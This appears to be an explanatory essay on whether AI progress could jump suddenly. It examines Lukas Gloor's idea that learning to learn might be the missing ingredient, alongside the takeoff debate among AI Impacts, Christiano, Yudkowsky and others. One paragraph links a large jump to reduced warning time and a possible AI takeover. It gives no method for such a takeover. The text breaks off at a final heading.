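# Could learning to learn cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

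## The debate over sudden AI progress, and what counts as a jump

Learning to learn means getting better at learning itself, so that later learning goes faster or in a better direction. A student who switches from rereading her textbook to testing herself on each chapter knows no more chemistry that day, but she will get through the rest of the course, and later courses, in less time. Machine learning researchers study the same thing in computer programs and call it meta-learning. In 2019 Lukas Gloor, who writes on long-term risks from AI, tentatively suggested that this skill might be what makes AI capability jump. His suggestion came late in the debate over whether very advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly.

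That argument is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

Two pieces published within a day of each other in February 2018 argued against a sudden jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The project found none of them convincing but still called the question open. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one,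 which will already transform the world. People who expect each stronger AI to be preceded by a slightly weaker one with nearly as much effect are called gradualists.

Neither piece claimed to have settled the question. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace announced the AI Impacts review and asked for any arguments it had left out. She noted that many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden, localized takeoff a substantial probability, so she concluded that she was "probably missing things".

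Fourteen months later, on 21 April 2019, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong asked where the rebuttals were. The user had found none by an established researcher that was longer than a comment, and was giving the sudden view less weight as time passed without one. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the best-known believers in a fast takeoff worked, replied that his colleagues still disagreed with Christiano but had not had time to write up why. *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019), Gloor's answer in the same thread, was a sketch of intuitions despite its title. Gloor wrote that he had never checked them with anyone, and hoped that readers who found them weak would not treat that weakness as further evidence against a fast takeoff.

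### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts uses the word "discontinuity" for a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, if the best chess rating had been climbing by 50 points a year and one new program added 250 points, the discontinuity would be five years. If a quantity had been doubling every two years and one advance multiplied it by eight, which is three doublings, the discontinuity would be six years.

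The review's own example is also from chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, and its top rating rose steadily for decades. In 2007, by AI Impacts' count, the rating jumped by slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. *Historic trends in chess AI*, the project's later analysis of the same record, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. Part of the jump came from a change in hardware. The association seems to have introduced a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, just as it moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also showed a large jump, though about 120 points smaller, so the software did advance, but by less than the association's ratings suggested.

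This method counts the first appearance of anything as an infinite leap. The first Xootr scooter, for example, took the world's stock of Xootr scooters from zero to one. AI Impacts therefore treats such cases separately. It also concentrates on leaps of ten years or more, and the chess case is smaller than that.

Christiano proposed a different test, based on world economic output rather than the AI systems themselves. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, a complete eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling, and so on.) The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires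 growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's test would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had, and it could well count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would have no precedent in about the last five thousand years. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The figures for those periods are sparse.

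Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known advocate of the sudden view, was happy to predict that the world would fail this test, but he thought output was the wrong thing to watch. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the 2018 essay and the conversation that followed, he expected world output to stay close to its trend right up to an abrupt end, because regulation and slow adoption would limit the effects of any AI not yet strong enough to get around them. If he is right, people watching economic figures would get no warning.

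### Four questions in one

The two measures can give different answers because "gradual or sudden" combines four questions. How much calendar time does takeoff last? Does one AI system far outperform the one before it? Does a single system improve in leaps during training? Does a leap happen in ability, or in what that ability achieves?

Calendar time is the easiest measure of a jump to separate from the others, because a smooth curve can be very steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progress can be fast but is continuous throughout. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20% of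 the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and gave about a 30% chance that it would last less than three years. If training AGI needed only a hundred-thousandth of the computation he had assumed, the chance rose to about 70%.

AI progress can also speed up without a sudden jump. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. The evidence came largely from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Faster progress of this kind can eventually put AI years ahead of its old trend without any single release accounting for the gap.

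An early exchange between Grace and Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, raised the difference between a leap from one system to the next and a leap within one system's training. Bensinger posted the exchange in 2018 as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Soares complained that people usually applied the label "discontinuity" to misreadings of his position. He thought an AI able to rewrite itself would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not regard this as the main disagreement. He argued that different teams will build AI in different ways, that each design will improve along a fairly regular curve, and that a few of those curves will be extremely steep near the start. He said Google's search engine had such a steep stretch between not working and working at least a little.

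His other example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Its designers rebuilt the architecture of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, rather than just training AlphaGo for longer. The new program had a steeper learning curve, though nobody claims that its skill jumped during training. The question for Soares was whether most of the improvement in early AGI would come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones.

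Grace replied that she usually had in mind one system doing much better than a previous one. She saw no reason why a leap during training would matter unless it left the finished system far ahead of its predecessor, and in that case she thought it more relevant to talk about the gap between the two systems.

The positions are closer than they sound, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose an old design has 100 units of ability and gains one unit a month, while a new design starts at zero and gains 50 units a day. The new design draws level after two days and reaches 350 after a week. Neither curve has a break, and the curve for the best system in existence only bends sharply on the second day. But an observer who sees only finished systems sees 100 followed by 350, a gain that would have taken almost 21 years at the old rate. Soares's steep curve has then become a discontinuity in Grace's sense.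 A gradualist would ask whether other teams would by then have built designs that gained two units a day, or ten, and the example cannot settle that. Gloor made a related point in his answer, which he kept separate from the idea about learning. If developers deploy a new leading system only every two months or so, a steep enough curve could look like a jump even without an underlying discontinuity.

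In this debate, "returns" means what a level of ability achieves in the world, and either ability or returns can leap without the other. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that might improve a little every year until one can reach the next island, so that a smooth rise in ability has an abrupt payoff. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were a huge leap in explosive power for a given mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Ability can also rise with little effect. Yudkowsky gives the example that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes almost nothing when design is no longer what delays vaccines.

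Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, describes a fast takeoff in two stages. First, AI that has fully automated AI research improves itself far beyond human level within months, while physical technology barely changes. Then inventions that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months or even days. Cotra would measure takeoff by the second stage, counting how many years' worth of progress, at the old rate, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year.

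Gloor's suggestion mainly concerns this last question, because he wrote of "a discontinuity in the returns of increased AI capabilities". The skill of learning might improve gradually while the results of a long period of learning change abruptly. He also wondered whether the skill itself might be closer to all-or-nothing, in which case ability would jump too. He did not choose between these two possibilities.

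A jump in ability is the harder of these to establish, because ability has no agreed unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares two popular charts of much the same AI progress. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score, and shows a fairly straight line. The other plots the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete, and curves sharply upwards. If the second scale were the true one, according to the essay, the step from Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5. Counting in years of past progress, as AI Impacts does, avoids part of this problem, since the date at which an old trend would have reached some level does not depend on the units. But someone still has to decide what the old trend was, and its shape depends on the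 scale. AI Impacts says it extrapolates by judgment.

Whether AI progress jumps affects how much warning people get and how large an advantage the first developer has. If each system is only a little better than the last, governments and safety researchers can learn from the weaker ones, and rivals stay close behind the leader. A large jump could remove both protections, though Grace thought a takeover was also possible, if less likely, without one. Fast progress can have a similar effect even without a jump, since a six-month lead in AI matters far more if, as in Cotra's fast case, it becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

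## The argument that learning to learn is the missing ingredient

Gloor presented his intuitions as loosely related themes and let readers look for the connections. The list below arranges those themes into an argument.

1. What a mind can do at a given moment (its snapshot intelligence) differs from how far it could develop in a good environment (its learning potential).
2. The world now holds a culture overhang, a stock of useful recorded knowledge that a good enough learner could exploit at once.
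3. Much of the recorded material is poor, so the scarce skill is telling good ideas from bad ones.
4. Small differences in this skill grow into very large differences over time.
5. A learner just above some level of the skill begins to improve its own way of learning, which helps it to improve further.
6. The skill may work like a switch, with little between off and on.

Conclusion: the returns to AI capability may jump when a system reaches that level.

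Everything on the list has some basis in Gloor's answer, but the order and the logical links are not his, and he put several of the points less firmly. He phrased the claim about a learner improving its own learning as a question and introduced the switch with "maybe". His example of small differences growing involves curiosity and productivity as well as judgment, so the list is narrower than his view. He headed the central theme "A candidate for secret sauce??". "Secret sauce" is the debate's nickname for a single missing ingredient that would make AI far more capable once found.

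### Potential and the store of knowledge

Gloor uses a thought experiment about Stone Age babies to explain the difference between snapshot intelligence and learning potential. Suppose time travellers pick the Stone Age couples most likely to have gifted children, give the couples modern nutrition and medical help, and bring the newborns to the present, where loving foster families raise them with excellent personal tuition. Gloor sees a good chance that some of the children would grow up to be fairly ordinary adults of close to average intelligence. Their parents, despite having similar potential, would still lack most of the knowledge and habits that modern life requires.

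The example allows that Stone Age potential could have been somewhat lower than today's, because the travellers choose the most promising couples and only some of the children need to do well. The argument holds as long as the gap in potential is much smaller than the gap in what adults can do.

Nobody can run the experiment, and archaeology helps less than one might expect. A lack of ancient ornaments is weak evidence that ancient minds were limited, although many scholars have used symbolic objects to date the appearance of modern minds. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* tests that approach against three present-day groups of African foragers, whose behaviour is unquestionably modern but who would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolism. This fits Gloor's distinction, but it cannot show how much potential any particular ancient population had.

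For an AI, someone also has to decide whether the starting point is the untrained network together with its training method, or a trained model at the moment when its developers let it choose what to study. Gloor's comparison between himself at 12 and at 19 suggests the trained model, but a later comment about small differences that compound over a training run suggests the untrained network.

The term "culture overhang" adapts an older idea, which Gloor credits to Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg. A hardware overhang occurs when someone finds a better algorithm and enough computing power already exists to take full advantage of it immediately. Gloor thought culture could play the same part. An AGI in the Stone Age would have had few useful tools. In 1995 it would have had many more, but the internet was new, and some ways of gaining knowledge or power did not exist yet. By 2019, he thought,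 it was arguably easier than ever for a single system to transform the world quickly.

That comparison mixes tools for acting on the world with knowledge to learn from, and an argument about learning depends mainly on the knowledge. Gloor later also separated culture from raw data. In a comment on *Is there a culture overhang?*, a question posted to an online forum, he imagined a world in the year 1500 where people had for millennia recorded and labelled everything they did. An AI could train on an enormous amount of data there, but the data would come from a culture far less advanced than today's.

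Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn a great deal as soon as it had access to the internet. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of that part of the book, one participant asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the material at all, but pointed out that anyone who gives this answer must also explain why the ability to use it arrives suddenly, which the amount of material does not explain.

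This objection is right about the overhang. A large library can only magnify the effect of a sudden gain in skill, not cause one. In a later comment, Gloor accepts that AI will read the internet while it is still weak. He wrote that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had all this knowledge available and did little with it. When it processed a book by Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on biases, it did not start to look for biases in its own thinking. On this view, the overhang is largely material that AI has already read and failed to use.

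*Is there a culture overhang?*, the question Gloor was answering, draws the opposite conclusion from the same stock of knowledge. It argues that people have shaped culture to be easy for other people to learn, pass on and recombine, so if AI learns in a similar way, training on culture should let it catch up with human knowledge quickly, make the easy discoveries nearby and then slow down. One commenter replied that individuals regularly go beyond the culture they grew up in. The best learning algorithms should also find the relevant parts of the cultural record faster than most people do, and so get past it faster. Gloor himself acknowledged that a culture that has already found and spread many good ideas may leave fewer undiscovered ones that would give a newcomer a powerful advantage. The overhang might then explain a fast catch-up, but a jump well beyond human ability would need a learner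 that keeps improving after it has used up what people wrote.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also denied that AI has a hidden resource that someone could suddenly release. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in AI ability, which some people expect because human abilities grew so rapidly on an evolutionary timescale. As Gloor summarised Pope's argument, early humans gained a great deal when they began learning from culture instead of each learning alone, whereas AI training already includes culture. Gloor accepted this account of humans but doubted the conclusion about AI, because he thought an AI could have all of culture in its training data and still not understand it well enough to build on it.

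### Telling good ideas from bad

Gloor wrote that some people either cannot tell good information from bad or draw biased conclusions even from good information. He expected an AI with judgment that poor to have little impact, even if it absorbed the whole internet. In a later example, he guessed that GPT-3, if it could think, would rate Stephen Jay Gould's writing on evolution about as highly as Richard Dawkins's. He clearly considered that a mistake, but many readers would disagree with him, which suggests that such judgment is hard to score.

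A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argued that a system can teach itself a subject only if it is better at telling good work from bad than at producing good work. It can then make many attempts, score them and train on the best. AlphaZero could do this because the rules of a game determine who has won. Mathematicians can do it because a proof is usually easier to check than to find. Most online advice and opinion has no such check, and a system with poor judgment could easily train itself on its worst ideas.

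Developers can also supply the judgment from outside. In the same discussion, Gloor suggested that an AI might become clever enough to tell good training texts from ones that were "dumb or subtly off". The reply was that this could cause a discontinuity, but probably not a big one if developers had already begun using earlier AI systems to filter or write the training text. The benefits of good judgment would then arrive gradually.

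### From a small advantage to a switch

To illustrate how small differences grow, Gloor describes two children who sit next to each other in fifth grade. The first is slightly more curious, somewhat more productive and a little more inclined to seek the truth. She or he scores 100% on tests, while the second, who is Gloor himself in the story, scores 95% (98% when he quoted the passage in a later comment). Over the following years, the first child reads more books, chooses better ones and connects their ideas, while the second begins to skim. By the end of university, the first has expertise in several subjects, can match or beat the second even in the second's own specialism, and gets a job at a leading AI company, while the second's intellectual skills are mostly useless.

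The story is invented, and studies of real pupils are a better guide to how often such gaps widen. Even if it were true, it would not show a jump. If a thousand children ranged in curiosity by tiny steps, their careers could vary by small steps too, even if the most and least curious ended up far apart. Gloor needs something more to explain an abrupt change, and he looked for it in learners that change how they learn.

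People clearly benefit from being able to direct their own learning. In the discussion of Pope's essay, one commenter imagined two ways a researcher could spend a week trying to think of a good AI experiment. In one, the researcher reads random selections from every AI paper and textbook ever written, spending exactly one second on each word. In the other, the researcher can follow promising ideas, reread confusing passages and stop to think. The commenter expected far more progress from the second. An opponent agreed, but saw no reason why self-directed learning should improve in bigger leaps than other parts of AI. The opponent also thought that, for the AI systems of 2023, most computing power was still better used to train them to predict text.

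The opponent also conceded that takeoff would certainly be extremely fast if AI went instantly from its state at the time to learning as efficiently as people do, with a far larger memory and 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to learn from. At one second per token, that is about 317,000 years of experience. So both commenters thought that a human-like learner could do extraordinary things with enough material. They disagreed about whether such a learner would appear suddenly or after a long series of worse ones.

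A better learner may also face delays it can't shorten by thinking. Another participant compared a person who spends a week designing an AI experiment, with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that spends an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment then takes three weeks to run, the person averages 56 days per success and the AI about 28, so the AI is only twice as productive. A learner that has to wait for results like these will improve slowly, however well it thinks. This limit matters much less when the learner can learn from existing text or by reasoning alone.

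Gloor offers the least support for the claim that the skill is all-or-nothing. His reason comes from the thought experiment about copies of himself, who would need plans they could revise as they learned, and he admitted that this flexibility might come in degrees. In his comment on Pope's essay, he suggested more modestly that learning potential might rise gradually while the results of a lifetime of self-directed learning jump once that potential passes some level. He placed humans above that level and chimpanzees below it.

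The If Anyone Builds It web page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes another way to get a sudden change, without any single skill having to work like a switch. Human success may have required many abilities to each be good enough. AI may still lack one or two of them, such as long-term memory or the capacity to keep learning, and its practical ability could jump when it gains the last one. But the thresholds that mattered for humans may not matter for AI, which had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start.

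### Better thinking instead of better code

Most accounts of AI improving itself involve engineering. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the standard version, in which an AI that can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new systems, quickly builds a more advanced AI, which builds a still more advanced one. In a related account, an AI inspects its own architecture and deliberately remodels it. Gloor found this related account a bit unrealistic.

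In his version, the feedback comes from what the system reads and thinks, and nobody rewrites the program or builds a successor. For example, a system might learn from some text how to weigh evidence, which helps it choose better texts. From those it learns how to plan its studies, and the better plan leads it to more useful material.

But the improvements have to last. A language model can learn from material in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects disappear with the prompt unless someone saves them. One commenter on Pope's essay thought the difference between temporary and lasting learning was important, because a researcher who spends a week on a problem is permanently smarter afterward. Another thought developers could usually train such gains into the weights without much trouble.

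In a later comment, Gloor also suggested that the loop could occur during training, with the recursion "in the model's thoughts." He liked the idea of general intelligence as a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing as the temperature gradually falls. Ordinary machine learning would first produce fairly superficial reasoning. The model might then start to improve its ways of reasoning as it trained, and the benefits would compound over the rest of the training run.

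In this comment, Gloor took Yudkowsky to expect an important algorithm that nobody has found yet. He suggested that the transition might not depend much on such a discovery if small differences between mind designs make a vast difference to their usefulness around the level of general intelligence. Learning to learn could still be the missing ingredient, but a model would pick it up during training without researchers having to invent it. Gloor thought that small changes to training settings might then have gigantic effects on models past the threshold. If he is right, a developer could reach the threshold through routine tuning, with no earlier breakthrough to alert anyone.

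In his comment on Pope's essay, Gloor links the threshold to scientific understanding. Many cultural practices work even though nobody knows why, such as complicated rules for preparing food that happen to protect people from poison, but science requires at least some people to understand what they are doing. Gloor expected a sudden change once AI could build one insight on another reliably enough that the results did not get worse, and he thought the improvement would then spread to everything the AI had read. A critic replied that moderately intelligent people who understand scientific reasoning already seem able to use it very well, and that brilliant people do not outperform them because they understand it better. Mastering the scientific method might therefore make an AI a competent scientist without making it superhuman. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the jump, although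 it doesn't address how much more an AI could read than any scientist.

In another comment, Gloor suggested why learners might end up in separate groups. Good habits of learning and planning may form an attractor, a state that a system moves towards if it starts close enough. An AI that began with roughly the right habits would use them to find better ones, and would end up thinking much like other good thinkers. An AI that began slightly too far away would give too much weight to unhelpful ideas, and might end up like an intelligent person with poor judgment or someone who never has an insight. Two systems that started out almost equal could therefore end up far apart, which the story of the fifth-graders does not explain.

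He gave no evidence that such an attractor exists. His 2019 answer contains an early form of the idea, which he called highly speculative. It implies that the best human learners grow more alike over time, which researchers could check. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because successful people may resemble each other simply from going to the same schools and reading the same books.

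### Why readers of self-help books do not take off

If reading and thinking can make a learner take off, people should have done it already. Many books give advice on how to study, plan and reason, and Gloor acknowledged that most readers find it somewhat useful but rarely life-changing. Another participant in the 2019 thread argued more broadly that because humans can already improve themselves, the smartest person, or the person best at self-improvement, should have taken off and become enormously powerful, which does not seem to have happened.

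That participant was objecting to a different idea, in which each AI designs a smarter successor. Its defender replied that people cannot edit their own source code, and that a self-help book only adds data to a brain whose hardware and operating system stay the same. Gloor cannot give this reply, because on his account the right data, used well, is enough, and people can run his loop. The participant also asked whether the returns to human self-improvement shrink until progress stops and, if so, why the same would not happen to AI.

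Organisations have tried to improve themselves this way too. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson imagined UberTool, a firm whose tools all help to improve one another, and asked whether investors should believe it would outgrow everyone else. He compared it with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out to build tools to help people build better tools. Engelbart's ideas shaped modern computing, but his group never got far ahead of everyone else.

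Gloor replied that people seldom lack advice and more often lack the ability to use it well. If the critical skill is finding what is useful in a large amount of material, giving someone a selection of the best material does the finding for them without teaching the skill. Gloor had noted earlier in the answer that "knowing" how to learn can mean either knowing what to do or being able to do it very well, and his reply depends on that distinction. He added that the best advice may be too obvious to help unusually gifted people, who have already picked it up by watching others.

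He then imagined someone who had never read any such advice and could never observe other people. That person might well take off, at least compared with their previous level, after reading a good selection of it or just from joining society. Gloor suggested that the first AI above the threshold may be in the same position. The comparison is weak for an AI trained on the internet, which has already processed the advice and many descriptions of people following it. His later account of GPT-3 fits such an AI better, because it compares early language models to ordinary people who receive good book recommendations and do not become polymaths.

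There may be a simpler reason why no human has taken off. People read slowly, forget much of what they read, cannot copy themselves and eventually die. Gloor's thought experiment removes several of these limits by giving his copies 1,000 years without ageing. But if time and memory account for most of the difference, the argument has less need for a switch. An AI that learned no better than a good student might still become very capable if it could study for centuries, and its progress need not include a jump.

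Gloor's reply also makes his hypothesis harder to refute. People without the skill gain little from advice because they cannot use it, and people with the skill gain little because they already know most of it. This would explain why self-help books have modest results, but we would also expect modest results if there were no threshold. The same problem could arise with AI. If a system reads everything and improves only slightly, a defender of the hypothesis can say it was below the threshold. If the system takes off, the defender can say it was above the threshold.

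To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the skill separately from its results. For example, they could give a series of gradually better models a set of documents of known reliability and score how well each model picks out the good ones. They could then let every model study the same library for the same length of time and test what it had learned. Gloor's hypothesis predicts that, at some score, a small improvement in judgment will greatly increase what a model gains from the library. Steady gains across a wide range of scores would count against the hypothesis, but only if he had named that score in advance. Otherwise, he could always place the threshold a little higher.

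## The copies aged 12 and 19

Gloor bases his suggestion that the skill might work like a switch on a thought experiment about himself. He imagines that a computer simulates his mind as it was when he was 12, and that copies of this simulated boy live in a virtual reality. The copies do not age, and they have 1,000 years, as they experience time, to take in the entire internet. Their task is to gain enough knowledge and skill to produce intellectual work that is new and useful to the world. Gloor then imagines giving the same task to copies of himself at 19.

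He guessed that the 12-year-olds would probably not achieve much. He thought the 19-year-olds would probably fail too, but had some chance of producing something extremely useful. For the sake of the comparison, he then assumed that the older group succeeds and the younger group fails, and asked what would happen at the ages in between. It was not evident to him that the results would improve gradually, and he thought a jump was at least plausible. He also admitted that this way of thinking about AI might be too anthropomorphic.

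So the older group's success is an assumption, and Gloor guessed that they would more likely fail. If the 19-year-olds would fail, any step must lie above their level, perhaps at age 25 or at a level few people ever reach.

His "some chance" is also ambiguous. He may have been unsure about a fixed fact, whether he was mature enough at 19. Or he may have meant that luck matters, so that the same group could do brilliant work in one run and waste its thousand years in another. In that case, the chance of success might rise smoothly from, say, 2% at age 12 to 20% at age 19, even if every run ended in either brilliant work or failure.

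### What two endpoints can show

Suppose we score the younger group's results at 0 and the older group's at 100. These two scores are equally consistent with a steady rise of about 14 points a year, a sudden jump from 0 to 100 at age 15, and a continuous but very steep rise from 5 to 95 between ages 15 and 16.

Children grow up gradually, but it does not follow that what they could achieve in 1,000 years also increases gradually with age. Anyone who expects a gradual increase needs a further reason, as does anyone who expects a sudden jump.

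Nobody knows how much AI progress corresponds to a year of growing up, either, so even gradual improvement between 12 and 19 could correspond to a large jump from one released model to the next.

### What might change between 12 and 19

Gloor suggests that the step may be the ability to divide work sensibly and to make plans flexible enough for the copies to reconsider their whole approach as they learn. No group could write a good 1,000-year plan on its first day, because it would not yet know which subjects matter or which sources to trust.

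An invented example shows how much flexibility could help. Suppose that one research programme in ten is good, and that a group picks one at random, reviews its choice every 50 years, and keeps a good programme once it has one. A group that never recognises a bad programme has a 10% chance of ending the millennium with a good one, while a group that always recognises a bad programme and picks another has an 88% chance, because it gets up to 20 tries.

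But the chance rises gradually across the groups in between. A group that recognises a bad programme at one review in ten has a chance of about 26%, and one that does so at every second review has a chance of 66%. Openness to revision can therefore make an enormous difference without causing a sudden jump. For a jump, the copies would need something more, such as a habit of revision that itself improves with use.

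The copies have far too much to read, so it matters how they divide the work. If they all choose the same popular pages, most of their effort is wasted. If they specialise so narrowly that they can't follow one another, nobody can combine what they know. They also have to divide the work differently as their goals change, which requires the same flexibility.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how well different divisions of labour work for AI agents (models that act in steps and use tools). They compared 260 set-ups, giving single agents and teams the same total computing budget. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in a crafting game, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a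 single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

Dividing labour well therefore includes recognising when a job should not be divided. But the researchers chose the team designs in advance, so the results do not show whether the ability to choose a good design develops suddenly or gradually.

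In a later comment, Gloor applied the same pattern to one of Cotra's scenarios, in which an AI company's data centre contains something like a virtual civilisation. He thought that AI workers below the threshold might do a great deal but achieve little, while those above it would delegate well, judge ideas well and keep getting better at learning.

### Assumptions inside the story

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories of this kind "intuition pumps". According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, he tested them with a method from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, "turn all the knobs". The reader changes one detail at a time and checks whether the intuition remains. If changing a detail that should be irrelevant also changes the intuition, that detail was probably producing it.

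If the condition that the copies do not age means only that they never grow frail or die, the 12-year-olds turn 19 after seven years and still have 993 years left. Any large difference between the groups would then have to come from something that went wrong in those seven years, such as bad habits picked up in a childhood without adults.

The comparison therefore needs the stronger assumption that the copies' brains stop maturing but can still learn. It may not be possible to separate maturing from learning, because learning also changes the brain. The 12-year-olds could acquire good judgment in their first few decades if it comes mainly from experience, but they might never acquire it, however much they read, if it depends mainly on physical development. The nearest equivalent to physical development in AI would be a larger or better-designed network, which a system could not get from reading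 alone.

The copies also have to avoid the mental effects of extreme old age. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by uploaded people, Hanson (2016) predicts that minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. He thinks that within "a subjective few centuries" they could no longer compete with younger minds and would have to retire. He extrapolates from other complex systems, since no mind has lived that long. If he is right, both of Gloor's groups would be past their mental peak for most of the 1,000 years. They could restart from saved copies of their younger selves, but the new copies would have to learn everything again.

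The older group also starts with more knowledge. At 19, Gloor had spent seven more years in school, reading and dealing with other people. Someone could explain some of what he had learned to a 12-year-old in an afternoon, such as which academic subjects exist and what researchers do all day, but some of it may have been judgment that can't be taught by explanation. The 19-year-olds are probably more patient too. A group of 12-year-olds might plan well and still give up because they were bored or lonely, and an AI need not share that weakness.

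Gloor's scoring could create a jump by itself, because it counts only whether a group produces something new and useful. Suppose the 14-year-olds finish with a sound grasp of the mathematics of 1900, the 16-year-olds reach the mathematics of 1990, and the 18-year-olds prove a few new theorems. Knowledge improves steadily from group to group, but only the third group scores, because other people had already discovered what the first two learned. This would still be a jump in returns, which is mainly what Gloor was writing about, but it would not require a sudden change in the skill of learning.

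#### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one person start with the same beliefs, gaps and prejudices. If one of them finds a bad argument convincing, the others probably will too, so asking them to check it adds little. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for the information in a group's combined estimate when the members' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, then m members are worth

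m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth about 9.9 independent thinkers, and no number of copies can be worth more than 10. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured shared errors in copies of AI models. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players give one another hints, and assigned each player one of two hidden conventions for interpreting the hints. The copies read the opening rounds of 250 games and had to work out each player's convention. When there was evidence, a copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Three copies were all wrong about the same player in 9% of cases, whereas the rate for three equally accurate independent readers would be 0.15%. The three copies were therefore equivalent to 1.11 independent readers.

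A weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, was wrong 32% of the time, but three copies of it were equivalent to 1.64 independent readers. The stronger model made fewer mistakes, and most of them were common to every copy. If people are similar, Gloor's older group might gain less from having many members than the younger group, even though each older member is better.

The comparison is limited because the AI copies all read the same short record, whereas Gloor's copies could read different books for centuries and become different people. But even different people tend to be wrong about the same things. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three human forecasters were all wrong about 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, shared more errors than forecasters on different teams. *Correlated Errors in Large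 Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of test results, when two different AI models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Shared blind spots do much less harm when copies split up the reading than when they check one another's conclusions. If a thousand copies each read a different book, together they have read a thousand books. But Gloor thinks the scarce skill is telling good ideas from bad, and extra copies help least with that.

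#### No laboratory, and only one person

Gloor gives the copies the internet but does not mention laboratories or outside colleagues. The copies could do mathematics, write software or reinterpret historical documents. In chemistry or medicine, both groups might fail, however well they had learned, because they could not test their ideas.

Gloor doesn't specify the speed of the simulation, which affects how much the copies could consult outside scientists. At 1,000 times human speed, the whole project would take one calendar year. The copies would wait almost three years of their own time for a scientist to reply the next day, though they could still exchange hundreds of messages before the project ended. At a million times human speed, the project would take less than nine hours, and most scientists wouldn't reply before it ended.

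This isolation makes judgment more important than in ordinary research. A scientist with a bad theory often finds out when an experiment fails, but the copies might keep developing a bad theory for centuries. The story may therefore exaggerate how much depends on judgment, at least for an AI that can run programs and experiments and learn from the results.

Finally, the story is Gloor's recollection of his own development, and another person might have been ready at 10, or never. Even if his abilities did jump, that would be weak evidence about AI, whose abilities don't develop in the same order as a child's. A language model can know more chemistry than any 19-year-old and still plan worse than a 12-year-old, so it has no single equivalent age.

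### Changing the story

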